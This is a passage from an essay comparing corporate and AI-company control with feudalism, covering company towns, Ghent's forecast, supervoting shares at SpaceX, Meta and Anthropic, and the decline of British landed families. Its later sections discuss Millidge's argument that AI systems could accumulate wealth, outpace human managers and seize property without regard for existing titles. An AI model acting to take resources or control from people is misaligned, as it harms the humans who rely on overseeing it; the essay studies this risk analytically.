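This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because SpaceX has a large say in who the residents are. It hires most of them and owns most of the homes. Even with a secret ballot, a critic who lost a job and a company house would probably have to leave the city and lose their vote.

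The workers could always leave, which villeins could not lawfully do. Ely wrote that the company's power in Pullman "can be avoided only by emigration", but many residents did leave. One woman who had lived there for two years knew only three families who had been there when she arrived. "We call it camping out," she told him. The ten-day lease made it equally easy for tenants to leave and for the company to evict them, whereas custom made it hard for a lord to remove a villein.

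Workers' ability to leave also limited what owners could charge. The economic historian Price Fishback found that coal miners in the early twentieth century moved often between hundreds of competing mines, so a mine that charged high rents or store prices generally had to pay higher wages to keep its workers. On his account, company towns exploited miners much less than their reputation suggests. The argument is weaker during a depression, when no other mine is hiring, or a strike, when a company could evict the strikers' families as well as stop their pay. In Elizabeth Anderson's terms, these employers extended their private government from the workplace into the home, and workers who quit lost their job and their home at once.

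People in all these towns could also appeal to a higher authority, though it often sided with the owner. President Cleveland's troops helped defeat the Pullman strikers, and the ruling against the company came four years later, by a single vote. At Starbase, campaigners who had sued over the beach closures lost in June 2026, when the Texas Supreme Court ruled that private groups could not enforce the public's right of access (Langford and Lindell 2026, *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to block beach closures for SpaceX launches*). In September a federal court refused to stop SpaceX from swapping 683 acres for more than 700 acres of a wildlife refuge (Rowe 2026, *Federal court allows SpaceX and Federal Government to proceed*). State regulators approved the data centre's gas turbines in November.

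Texas can still change what its cities may do, and voters can replace the state government, whereas the king's judges would not hear a villein's complaint about his dues. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, campaigned on halting approvals for data centres until Texans have better protection.

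## The American corporation and the forecast of a benevolent feudalism

In April 1902, seventeen years after Ely saw a benevolent feudalism in Pullman, the American socialist journalist W. J. Ghent predicted one for the whole United States in a magazine article. The article soon came out as a pamphlet, *The Next Step* (Ghent 1902), and that autumn Ghent expanded it into a book, *Our Benevolent Feudalism* (Ghent 1902). He wrote that he had never met the idea before he outlined the article, so he probably did not take it from Ely.

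Ghent started from the wave of company mergers around 1900. The 1900 census counted 183 merged manufacturing companies, with 14 per cent of the country's factory output, and Ghent guessed that their share had reached nearly a third by 1902. US Steel, formed in 1901, made 67 per cent of American steel. Ghent expected the mergers to go on until a few magnates, or "barons", owned every industry worth having.

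Below the barons, Ghent ranked eleven more classes by how much comfort each gave the barons. The "court agents" came second. They were editors, ministers, professors, lawyers, judges and politicians, who would keep their posts as long as they said what the barons liked. Skilled workers came sixth, and tramps and the unemployed last. Workers could still resign, but few would dare, because the owners of all the big industries would share a blacklist. Ghent called this "bondage to the job" and expected it to replace the villein's bondage to the land. The barons would be benevolent because they feared the voters. They would hand out pensions and build model villages, and elections would continue, much as the Roman Republic kept its name and forms under Augustus.

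Ghent also ruled out the return of some feudal institutions, namely oaths of loyalty, labour services, private armies and the court leet, in which the lord of a manor punished petty offences. He expected the barons to get the same results more quietly through wages, the ordinary courts and the state militia. This leaves very little of feudalism in either of its two meanings, because the barons would influence public power without holding it and would take their income through the labour market. If all his predictions had come true, "oligarchy" would have been a better name for the result.

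### Scoring the forecast in the 1950s

Ghent set no date and said the new order would arrive so gradually that nobody would be able to say when it had begun, so his general thesis is almost impossible to refute. His particular predictions are easier to check, and half a century was long enough for them to come true.

| What Ghent predicted | What had happened by the mid-1950s | Score |
|---|---|---|
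| A few magnates would own industry and face no competitors | Large firms dominated, but US Steel's share of steel had fallen to about a third | Half right |
| Managers would become a salaried class | They had | Right |
| Small shareholders would disappear | About 6.5 million Americans owned shares in 1952 | Wrong |
| Unions would win no considerable gains | About a third of employees outside farming belonged to a union, and real pay had more than doubled | Wrong |
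| Farm children would give up on the city and farm like their parents | Farming's share of the workforce had fallen from about 40 per cent to 10 | Wrong |
| Employers would give up private armies and company stores | Most had, but only after the 1930s | Right, but late |
| Judges would obey the magnates | Courts mostly sided with employers until 1937 and much less afterwards | Right for a generation |
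| The press would defend the magnates, and voters would stay quiet | Most newspapers opposed Franklin Roosevelt, who won four presidential elections | Half right |

By Ghent's figures, the merged companies in the 1900 census paid their workers an average of $487 a year. That was worth about $1,560 in 1955 money, since prices had risen a little more than threefold. A factory worker in 1955 earned about $3,900, two and a half times as much, and worked about 41 hours a week instead of 59.

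Ghent was most wrong about taxes. He treated talk of an income tax as one of the empty threats Americans made to vent their frustration. This was reasonable in 1902, since the Supreme Court had struck down a federal income tax seven years earlier. But the states amended the Constitution in 1913 to allow one, and Congress added an estate tax in 1916. In 1955 the top rate was 91 per cent on income and 77 per cent on estates. Few rich people paid close to these rates, because the top rate on capital gains was 25 per cent and gifts to charitable foundations were untaxed. Still, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest 1 per cent's share of American wealth fell from more than 40 per cent just before the First World War to about 30 per cent in the 1950s.

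Antitrust law, which forbids companies to monopolise a trade, weakened the magnates less than its reputation suggests. Ghent had cited the Northern Securities Company, which combined rival railways, as evidence for his forecast. The Supreme Court ordered it to dissolve in 1904, by five votes to four. In 1911 the Court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller kept the same fractional stake in each of them as he had held in the old company, and he became richer when their shares rose. US Steel won its antitrust case in 1920, and it lost its dominance to competitors.

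Ghent was most accurate about the courts and strikes, though he expected the magnates to be gentler than they were. He named the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company among the firms that gave pensions to faithful workers, and he expected the militia to show "a finer restraint" because its officers would fear public anger. In April 1914 Colorado militiamen, some of whom had recently been company guards, attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow. About twenty people died, including eleven children. Federal judges continued to forbid strikes until Congress restricted the practice in 1932. In 1935 Congress made employers bargain with unions and set up public old-age pensions that did not depend on an employer's goodwill.

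Ghent's forecast would have looked good in 1928. Company pensions were spreading, unions had shrunk to about a tenth of the workforce and judges were friendly to employers. He believed that if voters ever united, the magnates could frighten them with the prospect of a financial panic. But the worst depression in American history began in 1929, while the magnates were in charge, and the threat lost its force. The two world wars also pushed tax rates far above anything Congress had passed in peacetime. Ghent had written that "the collective popular will" could prevent the new order, but he did not expect it to. Part of his forecast looks better again today, since union membership is back to about a tenth of employees.

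### Owners who do not rule

Ghent was right that the managers of great companies would be salaried, but he assumed that a baron would stand above each of them. Thirty years later the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means found that many companies had no such baron. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1933; first published in 1932) examined the 200 largest American companies outside banking. At the start of 1930 these companies had about $81 billion in assets, which was nearly half the assets of all American corporations outside banking and about 22 per cent of the nation's wealth.

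*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) had already sorted the companies by who could choose the board of directors. In a few, one person or group owned a majority or nearly all of the shares. In others, a holder with perhaps 20 or 30 per cent had control because everyone else's holdings were small. A third group was controlled through a legal device such as a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of a second company controls the second with about a quarter of the money. The Van Sweringen brothers of Cleveland used longer chains to control railways worth more than $2 billion with less than $20 million.

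The last type was management control, where no shareholder owned enough shares to control the company. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) had 567,694 shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1 per cent of the shares. Few of them came to the annual meeting. The managers sent the others a form, called a proxy, that let a committee picked by the managers vote on their behalf, so the directors chose their own successors. Berle and Means compared this to the Catholic Church, in which the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope. They put 44 per cent of the 200 companies in this group, with 58 per cent of the assets.

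Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control. A farmer who owns a horse decides what it does, feeds it and buries it when it dies. A shareholder has none of these powers or duties, but has a right to whatever dividends the directors declare. Some twenty years later, *A. A. Berle and the Corporate Soul*, in Dissent, said that the complexity of corporations had made stockholder control a myth.

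Some critics think Berle and Means overstated their case. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that they had only presumed management control in many of the companies, because they could not identify the large shareholders. The economist Edward Herman re-examined the data and found management control in about 41 per cent of the largest companies in 1929, close to their figure. By the mid-1970s, he found, it had spread to more than 80 per cent. Since then much of the voting has passed to fund managers. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, rather than the millions of savers whose money they invest, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies.

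Berle and Means wrote that a "corporate system" had grown up as there was once a feudal system. They meant that the corporation had become as important to society as feudalism had been, not that the two worked alike. They wrote of a "new form of absolutism" and of "new princes" when describing the people in control, and they thought the great corporation could rival the state. In 1954 Berle went further and compared corporate executives to medieval kings. Subjects with a grievance had once petitioned the king's conscience, and Berle hoped that companies were developing a conscience and would need some similar way for people to appeal. Unlike Ghent, he welcomed this kind of benevolence.

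Their findings undermine the simple comparison between capital owners and lords. The lord of Borley owned the manor, took its income and held its court, whereas in the AT&T of 1930 the shareholders took the income and the managers gave the orders. A retired teacher with ten shares had less say over the company's 454,000 employees than a foreman did, while the president could shape a town's prospects with hardly any of his own money invested in the company. He lost this power if he lost his job, and he could not sell the job or leave it to his son.

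The separation of ownership from control matters much less to the people who take the orders. A telephone operator had the same hours and supervisor whether or not her employer had a dominant shareholder. Some medieval lords were also institutions that nobody owned. The fellows of Merton College ran the manor of Cuxham but had no personal shares in it to sell, and the villeins still owed their labour. A company controlled by its managers is more like a college or abbey with estates than like a baron.

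### Ten votes a share

The founders of several of today's largest companies have partly reunited ownership and control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than the shares sold to the public. Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each. The founder keeps 100 million shares with ten votes each, and the public buys 900 million with one vote each. The founder has 1 billion votes against the public's 900 million, so he holds 52.6 per cent of the votes while owning 10 per cent of the company. He keeps a majority as long as he owns more than about 9.1 per cent of the shares. With ordinary shares he would need more than half, so the special votes let him sell over $40 billion more stock without giving up control.

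The founder also bears little of the cost of his mistakes. If he spends $5 billion on a project that fails completely, his holding loses $500 million and the other shareholders, who cannot vote him out, lose $4.5 billion.

Shares with unequal votes are an old device. In 1925 the investment bank Dillon, Read controlled the car maker Dodge Brothers through voting stock worth about $2.25 million, in a company worth more than $130 million. The public outcry led the New York Stock Exchange to turn away companies that sold non-voting shares, and the exchange did not relax its rules on unequal votes until the 1980s.

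Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta almost exactly matches the arithmetic above. In spring 2025 he owned about 13.5 per cent of the company, mostly in shares with ten votes each, and had about 61 per cent of the votes. In October 2022 a large investor, Altimeter Capital, publicly asked him to cut staff and cap his spending on virtual reality, which he was free to refuse. Meta's share price had fallen by about two thirds in a year. Two weeks later he dismissed 11,000 employees, but he went on spending heavily on virtual reality. Shareholders could not outvote him, but they had sold their shares, and a falling price hurts a founder who pays his engineers partly in stock.

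Elon Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger. He held 48.4 per cent of the company and more than 82 per cent of the votes at the end of June 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). The stake includes shares he can claim only by exercising options. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the company went public, states that holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves. Only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of these shares. Fortune (2026) reported that pension officials complained he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

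The Council of Institutional Investors, a group of pension funds and other large investors, asked Musk in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) to let the extra votes expire after seven years. His plan had no time limit. The council also objected to rules that would bar shareholders from suing as a group and send their disputes to a Texas business court or private arbitration. Shareholders would need 3 per cent of the stock to sue on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $60 billion at the price SpaceX reached soon after its flotation.

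### Who controls the AI companies

SpaceX has owned Musk's AI company, xAI, since February 2026, so his votes decide its direction too. Other leading AI companies have used trusts and foundations as well as special shares.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The buyers included its suppliers Google and Broadcom. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly hold a single Class F share that gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Because their majority comes from this one share, the rule that a founder must keep one share in eleven does not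 apply. An eighth founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group, but Anthropic told Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*) that it was still fair to call him a cofounder.

The 50.1 per cent covers general matters, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic set the trust up so that somebody other than investors would weigh its public purpose. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust takes over only when enough founders have left. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.

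No founder controls OpenAI. In its October 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 per cent of the business and the right to appoint and remove the directors, while Microsoft received about 27 per cent. Later fundraising diluted both stakes.

| Company | Who controls it | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk | 48.4% (June 2026) | Over 82% |
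| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% (2025) | About 61% |
| Alphabet, with Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly 12% (2025) | Just over half |
| Anthropic | Seven founders; a trust elects most directors | Control does not depend on it | 50.1% on general matters (October 2026 filing) |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | About 26% (October 2025) | Appoints and removes the directors |

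Only Musk comes close to owning half of his company. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 and leave a salaried chief executive to run the business day to day, rather as a great landowner left a steward to run his manors.

OpenAI's recent history shows that formal control can give little power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees had no votes, but the company was worth little without them, and like the tenants of the 1350s they had somewhere else to go. AI companies also depend on their suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed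 to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

Founder control therefore restores one feature of lordship, since the same person again has a large property and the final say over how to run it. It does not give the founder a court or a police force, and his power over employees is that of any employer. The people he has newly subordinated are the other shareholders, who are unlike peasants because they chose to buy shares with few votes, can usually sell them within seconds, and in many cases have made a lot of money from them.

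Supervoting shares do resemble a fief in that their power belongs to a particular holder. At SpaceX, the ten-vote shares turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells them, so a buyer gets the income without the extra votes. Special votes can also become hereditary, as fiefs did. After Congress raised the top estate tax rate to 70 per cent in 1935, Henry Ford and his son Edsel divided their company into non-voting shares (95 per cent of the total) and voting shares (5 per cent). They left most of the non-voting shares to the new Ford Foundation, free of tax, and the family kept the votes. When the Ford Motor Company went public in 1956, the family received special shares with 40 per cent of the votes. Their descendants still hold 40 per cent of the votes while owning about 2 per cent of the stock.

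## British landed families in the Industrial Revolution

By 1870, many of Britain's landed families had kept their estates for far longer than the Fords have controlled their company, which is more than a century. They still dominated Parliament a hundred years after the first cotton mills opened, but over the next three generations they lost most of their political power and much of their land. People who expect capital owners to stay in charge of an economy run by AI have to explain why the landed families lost power.

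### The great estates

In 1872 Lord Derby, who owned a large part of Lancashire, asked the government to count the country's landowners. Radicals were claiming that a few hundred men owned half of England, and he expected the count to embarrass them. The resulting *Return of Owners of Land* (1873) showed that they had exaggerated, but by less than he had thought.

A newspaper article of 1886, *England's Land-Owners*, reported that 7,400 people owned half of the land, apparently counting the whole United Kingdom. The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), reports that some 7,500 families owned four fifths of the British Isles, including 56 per cent of England and 93 per cent of Scotland. The two counts cover much the same territory, so they cannot both be right, but even by the lower one, about one family in a thousand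 owned half the land. According to the economic historian Eric Jones, a quarter of England lay in estates of more than 10,000 acres.

The newspaper reported that fewer than 600 peers held 14 million acres, which brought in £13.2 million a year. On average, each peer held at least 23,000 acres and received at least £22,000 a year, when a farm labourer earned about £36. The newspaper valued the peers' land at £400 million, so their annual rents were only 3.3 per cent of its value, before deducting the cost of repairs.

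Acreage was a poor guide to income. The Duke of Sutherland had the most land, about 1.3 million acres, but it was mostly Highland moor and earned him around two shillings an acre. The 1873 Return of Owners of Land left out London, where the Duke of Westminster owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia.

John Bateman, an Essex landowner, corrected the official figures and published a list of everyone with at least 3,000 acres worth £3,000 a year. Friends urged him to include people who met either condition. In his preface, reproduced as *Bateman's Great Landowners*, he explains that this would have added 142 people with hardly any land in Lancashire alone, whom he took to be mainly mill-owners. By then, a list of great landowners left out many rich people.

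### Farms by contract, seats in Parliament by purchase

These families were not feudal lords, although many had feudal-sounding titles. They had owed the king no military service since 1660. They let their land by contract to tenant farmers, who hired the labourers, and either side could usually end a tenancy by giving notice.

English landlords also supplied more than land. The Devon Commission, an official inquiry of the 1840s quoted in D. A. E. Harkness's paper on farm tenancy, reported that English and Scottish landlords provided the farmhouse, barns, gates and fences and set the rent accordingly. Part of the rent was therefore a return on buildings. Most Irish tenants got bare land, built everything themselves and could be evicted at six months' notice, so an Irish landlord's rent was much closer to a charge for access to the land alone.

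Owning land did bring public power, though mostly indirectly. The Crown appointed the magistrates who judged petty crime and ran the counties, largely from among local landowners. Until 1871 an army officer could buy his rank, much as a French judge had bought his post. Peers inherited seats in the House of Lords with their titles, and kept them even if they sold all their land.

The pocket borough, a parliamentary constituency with so few voters that its owner chose the MPs, was the nearest British equivalent of a French lord's court. In 1802 the Earl of Caledon paid £60,000 for Old Sarum, a deserted hill town in Wiltshire that returned two members. The land brought in perhaps £700 a year and would have been worth about £20,000 as farmland, so he paid some £40,000 for the seats. Parliament abolished Old Sarum and 55 other boroughs in 1832 and paid the owners nothing. Owners of Irish boroughs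 that lost their seats in the union of 1800 had received £15,000 for each borough. Lawmakers in London struggled with the same question as the French deputies of 1789, whether a power over the public could be somebody's property.

Landlords could still pressure voters. After the election of 1868, some landlords in west Wales evicted dozens of tenants who had voted Liberal. The scandal helped bring in the secret ballot in 1872.

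### Strict settlement and the modern trust

French law after the Revolution made parents divide their estates among their children, while English families practised primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherited all the land. Until 1925, English law gave it to him automatically if his father left no will.

Leaving the whole estate to one heir kept it in one piece but did not stop him from gambling it away. Lawyers dealt with this through the strict settlement, which usually began when the eldest son married. Father and son signed a deed that made first the father and then the son owner for life only, and then gave the land to the son's eldest son, who was not yet born. Each life owner could collect the rents but could not sell the land.

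Judges refused to enforce deeds that tied land up for ever, so the grandson could break the settlement with his father's agreement once he reached 21. But at 21 he generally had no money. His father offered him an allowance, and in return he signed a new deed that put off full ownership for another generation. If each generation did the same, nobody owned the estate outright.

The deed also promised a pension to the widow and lump sums to the daughters and younger sons, which the family often borrowed to pay. These charges stayed the same whatever happened to rents. Suppose an estate brought in £10,000 a year and owed £1,600 to a widow and £2,400 in interest on a mortgage of £60,000. The owner had £6,000 left to spend. A 30 per cent fall in rents would halve that to £3,000.

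Rich families now use trusts for much the same purpose. Trustees own and manage the assets for the family, and in the common discretionary form no relative has a right to any particular share, so a creditor, divorcing spouse or tax inspector finds little that belongs to any one person. When the sixth Duke of Westminster died in 2016, newspapers valued the family's fortune at about £9 billion, but his will covered just over £600 million. British trusts pay a tax of up to 6 per cent of their assets every ten years, or up to about 17 per cent over thirty years, while the standard rate on a fortune left at death is 40 per cent.

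A modern trust can also last longer than a settlement, and in South Dakota, which abolished its time limit on trusts in 1983, it can last forever. The greater difference is that a strict settlement originally protected a particular estate in Norfolk or Devon, while a trust protects a sum of money that the trustees can move from land to railways to software. Parliament largely removed this difference in 1882. As Rothery explains in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, the Settled Land Acts let the life owner sell the land and choose how to reinvest the proceeds, which stayed in the settlement.

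### How the families lost their place

At first the Industrial Revolution made landowners richer. The Duke of Bridgewater's canal, which opened in 1761, carried coal from his own mines to Manchester. Growing towns needed building land and more food, which raised rents.

American grain harmed Britain's landed families. Railways opened the prairies, steamships made the Atlantic crossing cheap, and the price of British wheat fell from about 55 shillings a quarter in the early 1870s to under 23 in 1894. Germany protected its landowners with a tariff from 1879, but British governments did not, because most voters bought their bread and wanted it cheap. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, sometimes by half. Landlords on the heavy clay of Essex had trouble finding any tenants and let farms to Scottish dairymen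 at very low rents. Merton College had similar trouble filling its holdings at Cuxham in the 1350s.

Many landowners sold when conditions were favourable. In 1917 the government guaranteed minimum grain prices, and prosperous tenant farmers wanted to buy the land they rented. *The Estates Gazette* announced in 1921 that a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years, which *England Changing Hands* equates to 6 to 8 million acres, "if accurate". England and Wales cover about 37 million acres, so 6 to 8 million could be a quarter of the farmland but not of the total area. Rothery cites about 6 million acres for the longer period from 1910 to 1921, and notes that the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner doubt the established account.

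The sales were good business for the sellers, though people at the time mourned them. Thompson estimated that in the 1920s land returned about 3 per cent a year and securities 7 or 8, so someone who sold a £100,000 estate and bought bonds could more than double his income. The Strodes of Plympton in Devon, whom Rothery studied, moved their money from land into securities at the end of the war. The tenants who bought land did worse. Parliament repealed the price guarantee in 1921 and the price of wheat halved, according to Farmers Weekly's *How farming suffered post-WW1 from government's 'great betrayal'*.

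Death duties, the taxes on inheritance, also rose from a top rate of 8 per cent in 1894. Countryfile's *Why were so many stately homes demolished?* puts the top rate at 40 per cent in 1919, for estates above £2 million, and 65 per cent by 1940. A fortune taxed at 40 per cent on two successive deaths would shrink to 36 per cent of its original value, and at 65 per cent to about 12 per cent. Smaller estates paid much less, and Thompson thought the duties played a smaller part in the sales by the grandest families. Some owners demolished their houses to reduce the taxable value of their estates, and more than 1,000 English country houses had gone by the end of the century.

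Irish landlords lost far more. From the 1880s tenants organised rent strikes, and British governments decided to buy the landlords out by lending tenants the purchase price. Under the law of 1903, tenants repaid these loans over about 68 years. A similar plan had failed in France in 1790, where nobody lent the peasants the money. By 1914 the policy had affected the owners of around 11 million acres, more than half the island, according to The Spectator (1990). The Irish Free State's Land Act of 1923 finished the process and, in Joseph Sheehan's words, "removed the landlord from Ireland".

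The landed families' political losses are easier to date. London Review of Books' *Aspects of Aristocracy*, a review of another of Cannadine's books, describes their former hold on the state bureaucracy, the Church of England and, through pocket boroughs, the House of Commons. Most farm labourers gained the vote in 1884, and elected councils took over county government from the magistrates in 1889. Lord Salisbury, who left office in 1902, was the last prime minister to govern from the House of Lords. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and large incomes. The government won two elections over the issue, and in 1911 the peers gave up their veto because the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the Lords in 1999, and the government elected in 2024 set out to remove the rest.

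Cannadine treats the loss of land and office as parts of one decline, since a landowner who sold his farms also lost the tenants who would vote as he wished. Voting reforms would have weakened him even if he had kept all his land. The London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* describes the class as having sunk from "haughty idols" to "tourist guides" by 1990, when the historian Lawrence Stone reviewed Cannadine's main book.

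### Millidge's argument

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge cited the fall of the landed aristocracy to dispute a common reassurance about AI, that even if it does all the work, people will own the machines and live well on the returns, like an aristocracy with a very productive peasantry. He argued that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling the government, and still lost their dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully.

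One of his reasons is that the form of capital changed. Land had been the main productive asset, but then factories, railways and mines offered much higher returns to people who often started with very little. Piketty's estimates support him, since they put farmland at over half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 and under a tenth in 1910. Millidge expects AI to similarly create new assets, such as computing power and the AI systems themselves, and owning today's companies may not give anyone a share of them.

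An owner could avoid this problem by buying a small piece of everything. Millidge thinks that is impossible when growth is fast, because most of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders cannot invest in. This was true in 1800, when most cotton mills belonged to a family or a few partners who reinvested their profits, so a duke could not have bought 1 per cent of every mill in Lancashire. It was much less true by the 1880s, when railways and foreign governments sold securities to anyone. AI companies have been more like the early mills. Anthropic, for example, was already very large when it first sold shares to the public.

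Millidge argues that owners cannot capture all the value that others create with their property. A landlord who charges one market rent for a riverside field gets the same from a farmer as from a mill-owner who would have paid five times as much. To collect the difference, the landlord would have to know what the field was worth to each possible tenant, and nobody knew what it was worth to a new kind of factory. The mill-owner keeps the surplus and invests it. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up their own wealth in the same way.

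He contrasts this with feudalism, under which he thinks landowners took nearly everything their tenants produced. The evidence from Borley contradicts this, since custom limited Richard at Mere's dues to about a third of his crop. But the mistake helps his argument, because it means that tenants kept some of the land's value even when lords had courts and knew exactly what the land could grow.

Millidge calculates that if the old owners and their heirs capture 99 per cent of the value in each round of growth, they still have only half of everything after 69 rounds. If they capture only half, which he thinks is closer to the truth, they have less than 1 per cent after seven. This assumes that each round creates far more wealth than existed before. If total wealth merely doubled each time, owners who captured half of the gains on their holdings would keep three quarters of their previous share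 in each round, and would take about sixteen rounds to fall to 1 per cent.

Finally, he argues that owners often have little control over what they own, much as Berle and Means found for American shareholders. Shareholders lack their managers' knowledge of the business, and this gap would be far wider if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than people. On this account, people could lose control of their property well before they lost ownership of it.

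Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for the opposite forecast, that AI would freeze today's inequality. Nobody could get rich by working or founding a company, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and keep the same relative size. The British case fits this badly because landowners did not try to earn the best return. They accepted 3.3 per cent partly because land also brought status and influence.

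### Did the heirs stay rich?

Millidge's critics objected that the descendants of European nobles are still rich on average. There is good evidence for this in Britain. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses the official valuations of hereditary peers' estates at death and finds no fall in their average wealth during the farm depression. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. Until then, rich businessmen given peerages since the 1880s had kept the average up, which hid the losses of the older families. Peers' estates began to recover in the 1980s and regained their Victorian value after inflation, though not relative to everyone else's wealth.

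These figures leave out settled land, the property that lost value in the farm depression, so the finding is weaker for that period. Rothery found similar stability among 250 gentry landowners, who left an average of about £78,000 each in personal wealth. But for twelve who died between 1926 and 1935, he could also count settled property, which made up 82 per cent of their total wealth. John Sebright of Hertfordshire left £5 in 1890, which probably reflects his family's settlement more than how he lived.

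Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, avoided having to trace estates by treating everyone with the same rare surname as one large family. They took 634 surnames that 40 or fewer people had in 1881, picked out those whose bearers died rich between 1858 and 1887, and followed the names to 2012. At the start, a typical member of the rich group left about 187 times the average estate, but by 1999–2011 this had fallen to 3.6 times.

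Ordinary comparisons of fathers with their children make wealth look much less durable than the surname figures do. They imply that if a family starts out 100 times richer than average, its descendants four generations later will be only about 1.2 times richer. The surname figures imply a slower fall, to about 27, 11, 6 and then 3.4 times the average. Clark and Cummins attribute the gap to luck. One heir may lose money that the family's education and connections help the next to recover, and averaging over everyone with the same surname removes such accidents. The rate at which wealth fell toward the average hardly changed in the generations that faced the highest inheritance taxes.

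The real persistence of wealth may be greater. In *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, Cummins matched families' declared wealth to other signs of wealth, such as their house prices and leaked offshore records, and estimated that English elites conceal around 35 per cent of their inheritance. According to LSE's *English dynasties hiding 35 per cent of inherited wealth*, some of this probably sits legally in trusts or went to relatives as gifts, and some may be illegal evasion.

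However, the surname study partly supports Millidge as well as challenging him. Its rich families were not necessarily landed, since the list includes bankers such as the Rothschilds, and the early valuations omit land. More importantly, the families' wealth fell from 187 times the average to 3.6 times, an enormous relative loss. Someone with 3.6 times the average estate can own a comfortable house, but the average member of the group no longer ranks among the richest fifth of people at death. This fits Millidge's prediction that people will live better than today's billionaires in many ways while their share of the economy shrinks. He also thinks that many aristocrats' descendants are better off because the Industrial Revolution happened.

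### Was Britain lucky?

Another objection is that people notice the aristocracies that survived and overlook those that did not. Many French nobles lost their estates or their lives in the Revolution, and Russian landowners lost their property after 1917. In 1945 the Soviet authorities in eastern Germany took every estate of more than 100 hectares without compensation. Landed families fared differently in Ireland than in Britain, even while both were under one government.

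This makes Britain a poor guide to what owners should expect, but it weakens the reassuring view more than it weakens Millidge's argument. He assumed peace and secure property rights and argued that the owners would fade anyway. In most other countries, revolutions, invasions or land reforms took the owners' property before they could fade. Other people who think the distribution unfair, or AI systems that see no reason to respect existing titles, could likewise take property from the human owners of an AI economy.

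### Workers who want what the owner wants

The strongest objection to the comparison is that AI systems that reliably want what their owners want would be quite unlike the industrialists. Richard Arkwright, who built the first successful water-powered cotton mills, worked to make himself rich, and the dukes who owned land nearby had no claim on his inventions or profits. One reader of Millidge's argument imagined an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats held a given share of the capital, and the same share of industrialists and workers devoted themselves entirely to making those aristocrats richer. In that case, no value would pass from the owners to the people doing the work.

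This depends on making AI systems that dependable, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and on the law continuing to bar them from owning property. Owners could also still lose wealth to other people. A pension fund with shares in a supermarket chain would pay whatever the AI companies charged, and the companies' founders and suppliers would gain at its expense, as the mill-owners did at the landlords'. So these conditions would protect people as a group from AI systems better than they would protect one group of owners from another.

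Millidge accepts much of this. He recommends that people reserve for humans the ability to pursue long-term plans, and that they not build AI systems that can earn money, trade and copy themselves independently. If a duke's mills had run on workers without plans of their own, he would have had no rival like Arkwright to fear. He would still have lost his pocket boroughs in 1832 and the Lords' veto in 1911, because voters and their governments took those away, not his workers' savings.

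## Apple's App Store and the lord's mill

In some manors in northern England, the lord's monopoly on milling lasted into the nineteenth century, when some groups of tenants paid more than £10,000 to end it. Critics of Apple compare this monopoly with the App Store, which in most countries is the only place where iPhone owners can get apps. Apple checks every app before it goes on sale, and it usually keeps 15 or 30 per cent of what people pay for digital goods in apps.

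### The custom of the mill

Grain keeps for months but flour spoils, so households took a little grain to the mill every week or so. The English counterpart of the French *banalité* was a custom called suit of mill, which covered all the grain that people living on a manor used at home. The miller took his payment, called toll or multure, out of the sack before grinding the rest. Winter's *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill* (2026) reports a usual toll of one sixteenth at Bovey Tracey, a market town in Devon, in the 1680s. The historian John Langdon found that the same rate was normal across southern England in the fourteenth century. Status could also affect the toll. *Hand-Mills to Wind Turbines* mentions serfs who paid a thirteenth where free men paid a twenty-fourth.

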